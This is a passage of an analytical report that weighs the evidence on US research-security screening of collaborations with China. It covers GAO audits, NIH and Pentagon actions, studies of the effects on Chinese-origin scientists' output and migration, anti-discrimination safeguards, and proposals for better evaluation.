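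Refusals are better documented for research awards to small companies, because Congress told GAO to examine how 11 agencies check the applicants. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2024) describes an applicant whom NIH turned down because the lead researcher had probably taken undisclosed money from a malign Chinese talent programme. The Air Force refused a company that had hidden funding from a Chinese venture-capital firm. The Environmental Protection Agency had found no risks.

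These cases show that checks change some decisions. They don't show whether the refused companies would have leaked anything, or how many risky companies were approved. A later audit, GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2026), found that only three of 12 recommended practices had been fully adopted by all the agencies. The audit measured how well agencies follow a procedure, which is easier to audit than whether the procedure protects research.

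### Why better evidence is hard to get

Secrecy is part of the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law on small-business awards lets agencies act on a risk identified mainly from classified information. They must explain a refusal to the company without compromising national security, so outsiders may never be able to check whether the suspicion was right. The Pentagon told C4ISRNET that it does not normally disclose the criteria or weighting behind its threat assessments.

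The Pentagon has planned a year-long "damage assessment" of selected research projects, including some that the House Select Committee on China flagged. The committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* says the work was due to start within 45 days of a memo dated 9 December. The assessment could provide the best evidence yet of what China's armed forces gained. But officials chose at least some of the projects because they already looked suspicious, so the results won't show how often ordinary collaborations cause harm.

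Deterrence also leaves few records. If screening deters a professor from inviting a visitor from Harbin, no funder refuses anything and no paper appears. Wagner's method misses such cases, whether screening prevented a leak or a year of harmless research on cement.

Participants in a National Academies workshop suggested collecting data on where people go after their funding ends. If a university learned that several former visitors had joined weapons institutes, it could review what it had shown them. It would still need to find out whether they used what they had learned.

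NSF's Research on Research Security programme supports studies of risks, practices and policies, according to the National Academies. It could fund comparisons missing from existing studies. For example, the quantum pilot gave researchers a chance to compare whether risky ties fell faster in quantum science than in fields NSF had not yet begun to review. NSF's planned ban on restricted organisations would undermine that comparison by covering every field at once.

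The Pentagon's July 2026 list covers all of Fudan University but only one centre at Tsinghua, so researchers could test the effect of listing by comparing how American ties with the two universities change. The first useful results may not appear until 2028, because papers take so long to publish. The comparison could understate the effect if Americans also avoid Tsinghua for fear that it will be listed next.

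## What does screening cost science, and who bears the cost?

When a collaboration with China ends, an American laboratory may be rid of a source of leaks, lose a good colleague, or both. Several teams of economists and sociologists have tried to measure the damage to science by tracking whether scientists with links to China published less, lost funding or left the United States after scrutiny increased.

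### Life scientists after the NIH letters

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compares two groups of senior life scientists in the United States. The first group is 35,140 scientists who wrote at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. The second is 78,086 who had foreign co-authors in those years but none in China up to 2018. Comparing the first group with all other American life scientists would have been misleading, because people with foreign partners already tend to publish more.

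NIH began its investigations in August 2018. Jia and colleagues measured how the output of scientists with Chinese co-authors, and that of a comparison group, changed between 2015–2018 and 2019–2021. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, so without the investigations their output should have kept changing by about the same amount. Relative to the comparison group, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2% fewer papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, and citations of those papers fell by 10%. Their total output, including papers outside PubMed, fell by only about 1%.

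A 2% fall in papers is small. The fall in citations is much larger but harder to interpret, because Jia and colleagues can't tell whether the work got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite it.

Interviews with 12 scientists suggest that some of the harm was real. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one had nearly closed the laboratory. Others had lost access to equipment in China or to a good source of doctoral students.

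The effect also seems to reach well beyond the people NIH investigated. Even if all 721 scientists named in allegations to NIH had Chinese co-authors in those years, they would make up only 2% of the 35,140 scientists. The decline was no larger at universities where the press had reported investigations than at others.

### Fear, and who has left

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Yet 89% of respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

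These percentages are probably too high. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to the prosecution of Gang Chen, distributed the survey through its members and Chinese-American professional associations. Frightened people had more reason to answer, and respondents knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Screening was also just one source of fear. Government investigations were cited as a reason for feeling unsafe by 67% of respondents, and anti-Asian hatred and violence by 65%.

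Many more people consider leaving than actually do. Xie and colleagues also counted scientists with Chinese surnames who began publishing at American addresses and later published only from China. Across all fields, the number making this move rose from 1,062 in 2018 to 1,490 in 2021.

Xie and colleagues say the trend "picked up speed" after 2018. The yearly increase in departures did get larger, but their table shows that the growth rate fell from about 14% a year between 2010 and 2018 to about 12% afterwards. Their figures are good evidence that people have been returning to China for a long time, but they do little to show that scrutiny accelerated the return.

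### Students who chose another country

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, studied people earlier in their careers, using the public CVs of 129,223 students who began doctorates in science, engineering and related fields around the world between 2008 and 2019. They used names to infer which students were ethnically Chinese. From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American university, relative to other students. This is a fall of about 15%, since 24% of the whole sample went to American universities. The fall was larger among students from top universities.

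Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities became 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States. Established researchers there with Chinese names became 8–11% less productive than their colleagues.

China's growing appeal does not easily explain the students' choices. Many went to other English-speaking countries, and Flynn and colleagues found no increase in enrolment in China. The pandemic can't explain them either, because the data end in 2019.

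But the decline began with students who enrolled in 2016, two years before NIH's letters and the China Initiative, so screening does not explain its start well. Many of those students would have applied around the end of 2015, before Trump won the election. Flynn and colleagues blame a climate of hostility more than any formal policy, and find larger declines at universities in Republican-leaning states. Hostility seems a better explanation for the decline in 2018 than for its start in 2016.

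One estimate is that the United States lost 5,760 Chinese doctoral students between 2016 and 2019. The figure is rough because it draws on CVs posted online, and people who post them are not typical. Simply applying a 15% drop to the enrolment numbers behind the estimate would give a loss of about 4,100.

The study also suggests a less worrying explanation for some of the lost citations that Jia and colleagues found. Scientists in China cited American research less after 2016. Americans with Chinese co-authors probably had more readers in China, so their citations could fall even if their work was no worse.

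### Less money and new topics

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were from other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others.

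Many scientists had changed research topics. Gang Chen, for example, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Those who switched lost less funding on average, but switching did not measurably help scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers. The benefit is also uncertain because the scientists who chose to switch may have been better at winning grants anyway.

Li and colleagues can't tell how much of the lost funding came from rejected applications and how much from scientists who stopped applying. Some scientists may also have moved abroad, which would end most of their federal funding no matter why they moved.

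The study is an example of the work the new rules discourage. Two of its four authors are at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which the Pentagon listed in 2025, and one is at Northwestern University in Illinois. If the Northwestern author applied for a Pentagon grant, the paper could trigger mitigation. A Chinese state funder paid for the research, which is a reason to check it carefully but not to dismiss it.

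Evidence on the harm to China is mixed. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* that the China Initiative lowered the average quality of affected China-based researchers' papers and co-authors. Flynn and colleagues found little or no fall in output among China-based scientists who had relied on American research. Both findings can be right if those scientists kept publishing as much but with weaker co-authors. Chinese science has kept improving overall. The citation impact of Chinese papers with no foreign co-authors rose from about 15% below the world average in 2018 to roughly that average by 2025, according to Wagner.

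### Was screening the cause?

In all four American studies, the "after" period began when several things were getting worse at once. The table shows how well each study accounts for the main explanations other than screening.

| Study | Pandemic | Visa policy | Trade conflict and general hostility | China's attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jia and colleagues** | Decline began in 2019, but two of the three later years overlap with the pandemic | Can't separate it | Can't separate them | Few scientists moved, and their moves don't explain the result |
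| **Xie and colleagues** (migration) | Last two years overlap with it | Can't separate it | Can't separate them | Likely a large part of the trend, which began long before 2018 |
| **Flynn and colleagues** | Data end before it | Earlier research found no rise in student visa refusals | Treat them as part of the cause | Students went to other English-speaking countries instead |
| **Li and colleagues** | Most later years overlap with it | Can't separate it | Can't separate them | Moves abroad could explain some of the lost funding |

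Jia and colleagues made the most serious attempt to rule out the pandemic as the cause of the declines. They found larger declines in fields that depend more on NIH money, as one would expect if NIH's actions mattered. They also found larger declines in fields with more US–China collaboration, but China's closed borders could have caused those.

Even so, the China Initiative began only three months after NIH's letters, during a trade war. The studies therefore measure the harm to science from worsening US-China relations, and screening accounts for an unknown share of it.

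None of the studies' data runs past 2023, so it covers almost none of the effects of the Pentagon's matrix and none of the effects of the 2026 bans. In the earlier period, scientists mostly feared investigation and prosecution. Routine screening could frighten them less if it makes the rules clear, because many feared being punished for an honest mistake. But a ban could harm science more than the investigations did, because it ends even collaborations that a researcher has fully disclosed.

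### Did enforcement target Asian scientists?

Critics say that the China Initiative singled out scientists because of their Chinese origin. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academics, most of them of Chinese origin, and many of the cases collapsed. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* goes further, arguing that the initiative targeted Chinese scientists in the United States "who had any affiliations with China" instead of focusing on espionage. That is too strong, since thousands of scientists had such ties and few were charged.

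NIH replies that it had no part in the China Initiative and looks at "specific actions and not specific countries", according to Report on Research Compliance's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger* (2024). It says it is unsurprising that many of the scientists in its cases are Asian, because the Chinese government and Chinese institutions recruited so actively. GAO agrees that some Chinese programmes may target ethnically Chinese researchers.

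Recruitment probably explains much of why 74% of the scientists in NIH's 273 cases identified as Asian. Ordinary collaboration with China can't explain it by itself, because only 28.5% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors in Jia's study had names that suggested Asian heritage. Testing NIH's explanation would require knowing the ethnicity of everyone with an undisclosed Chinese post, including those who were never caught.

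Peter Zeidenberg, a defence lawyer who has represented scores of accused scientists, thinks many of the violations were not real concealment. He told Report on Research Compliance that applicants often left a foreign grant off one part of an application but revealed it in another, for example by listing papers that acknowledged it. His work defending these scientists may colour his view, and an incomplete form still breaks the rules. But someone who wants to hide a grant is unlikely to point the funder to a paper that names it.

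The United States can lose a scientist even when the case against them fails in court. Qing Wang, the Cleveland Clinic researcher against whom prosecutors dropped charges, had published about a dozen papers a year. The clinic dismissed Wang on the day of the arrest. Wang could not find work in the United States afterwards and returned to China, according to Zeidenberg, who had represented Wang.

In August 2024 Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH's director, acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers. *Pandora's Box* reports that the head of the Asian American Scholar Forum welcomed written policies as a way to reduce bias, while some other scientists thought the statement did not go far enough.

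### What GAO found

GAO found that serious violations were about equally common across races in NIH's cases. This is evidence against one kind of bias, but GAO could run that test only at NIH. The other four agencies it examined either don't collect data on race or can't link the data to their security reviews. The table shows what GAO found in 2025 when it looked for five safeguards against discrimination.

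| Safeguard | Agencies that had it | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Written procedures** | NIH, for every step | The Pentagon and Energy Department had no final procedure for handling allegations; NASA and NSF had none for mitigation |
| **Data on race or ethnicity** | NIH | The other four had no usable data |
| **Several levels of review** | All five | None noted |
| **Staff training that covers discrimination** | NSF | The Pentagon and Energy Department were developing it; NASA and NIH had none |
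| **Public commitment by leaders** | Energy Department, NIH and NSF | The Pentagon and NASA had made no explicit statement about security reviews |

None of the five agencies had assessed whether its safeguards worked, and GAO recommended that they all do so. NASA and NIH's parent department agreed, NSF said it would consider the idea, and the Pentagon did not comment. The Energy Department disagreed, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination and its civil-rights staff had reviewed it. This is a weak answer, because even a well-designed process can produce biased results, which an agency will miss if it doesn't examine them.

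Agency officials told GAO that they lacked staff and that researchers might fear how the government would use data on their race. An executive order from April 2025 may also limit analysis of such data, and NASA closed the office responsible for these reviews that same month. Without better data, nobody can check whether the Pentagon's reviews treat researchers of different ethnicities equally.

### British academics and the cost of paperwork

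British academics also report that security rules discourage them from working with foreign partners. In September 2026 Jones reported on a study that found tighter measures can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration. The University of Manchester's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes how the project's researchers used publication records to find British academics with foreign partners, then carried out a large survey and in-depth interviews.

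The study's method is a good way to learn how the rules affect people's attitudes, but it can't show how many collaborations the rules ended, and it tends to miss academics whom the rules deterred from starting one. The study is harder to dismiss as lobbying than some complaints because UKRI, which imposes due-diligence conditions on its own grants, funded it. Universities UK International, which represents universities, also supported the project.

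Compliance takes time even when a collaboration continues. Scientists told Jia and colleagues that they often had to consult university administrators because the rules on working with China kept changing. But university officials and others told GAO that the common disclosure forms had made reporting clearer and less burdensome.

Neither source estimates the cost of this work, but small demands can add up. If 2,000 researchers at a hypothetical university each spent five extra hours a year on forms, training and travel approvals, they would lose 10,000 hours, the equivalent of about six full-time jobs. The university must also pay its security staff. A small university with few foreign ties may need nearly the same expertise as a large one, so it could pay more per researcher.

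The harm from delays is also hard to measure, because it depends on when they happen, which a count of late decisions would not show. The Research on Research Institute's *Research security meets Open Science* points out that slow clearance can make a visitor cancel or a team miss a funding deadline. The Energy Department's advice to apply 45 days before a visit is a minor nuisance for a planned sabbatical but could rule out an urgent experiment.

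### When a lost collaboration is the aim

Security analysts see some of these losses as successes. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that collaboration between the United States and China in critical technologies peaked in 2019, and takes the fall since then as a sign that policies against China's exploitation of foreign research are "having an effect". Conroy (2024) reports that China's collaborations with other countries have also declined since 2020, but less than those with the United States. American policy probably explains part of this difference, though the trade war and general hostility could also have caused it.

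RUSI worries that British academics take too little notice of official warnings. If so, some of the chill they describe may be caution that the government wanted.

This reply is strong when the Chinese partner builds weapons. If a radar engineer stops working with the National University of Defence Technology and earns fewer citations as a result, the loss is probably worth it. The reply is much weaker for the life scientists in Jia's study. Some biology has military uses, but most medical research is far more relevant to treating patients. Jia and colleagues also found that the fields with the largest declines grew more slowly in both countries, so the United States did not simply gain what China lost.

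A justified decision can also hurt people who pose no risk. In 2026 Australia's foreign minister closed a joint science college run by the Australian National University and Shandong University, citing national security. The college had opened in 2022 with 61 students. According to Times Higher Education, it was still unclear in August whether its current Chinese students could finish their degrees.

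Wagner argues that current policies are best at ending the ties that raise the least security concern, which would make most of the losses unwanted. But China's growing ability to do its own medical research could explain much of the pattern. Li and colleagues also report larger funding losses in "high-risk" fields, but they call a field high-risk if many of its scientists stopped publishing, not if its research could help an army. Their finding therefore doesn't show that the losses were larger where security concerns were greater.

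Researchers could get better evidence by using the addresses in publication records to repeat Jia's comparison separately for people whose Chinese partners worked at defence laboratories and those whose partners worked at civilian hospitals. If both groups lost equally, screening would be discouraging collaboration without much regard to risk. Researchers would also need to check whether the Chinese partners found new collaborators elsewhere.

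Funders could also ask independent specialists to rate both ended and continuing collaborations, without telling them which had ended. Well-aimed screening should mostly end projects that the specialists consider useful to a foreign military and of little civilian value. The Pentagon could start with the more than 80 terminations from its 2026 audit, since universities should still have the contracts and the staff who know what each partnership did.
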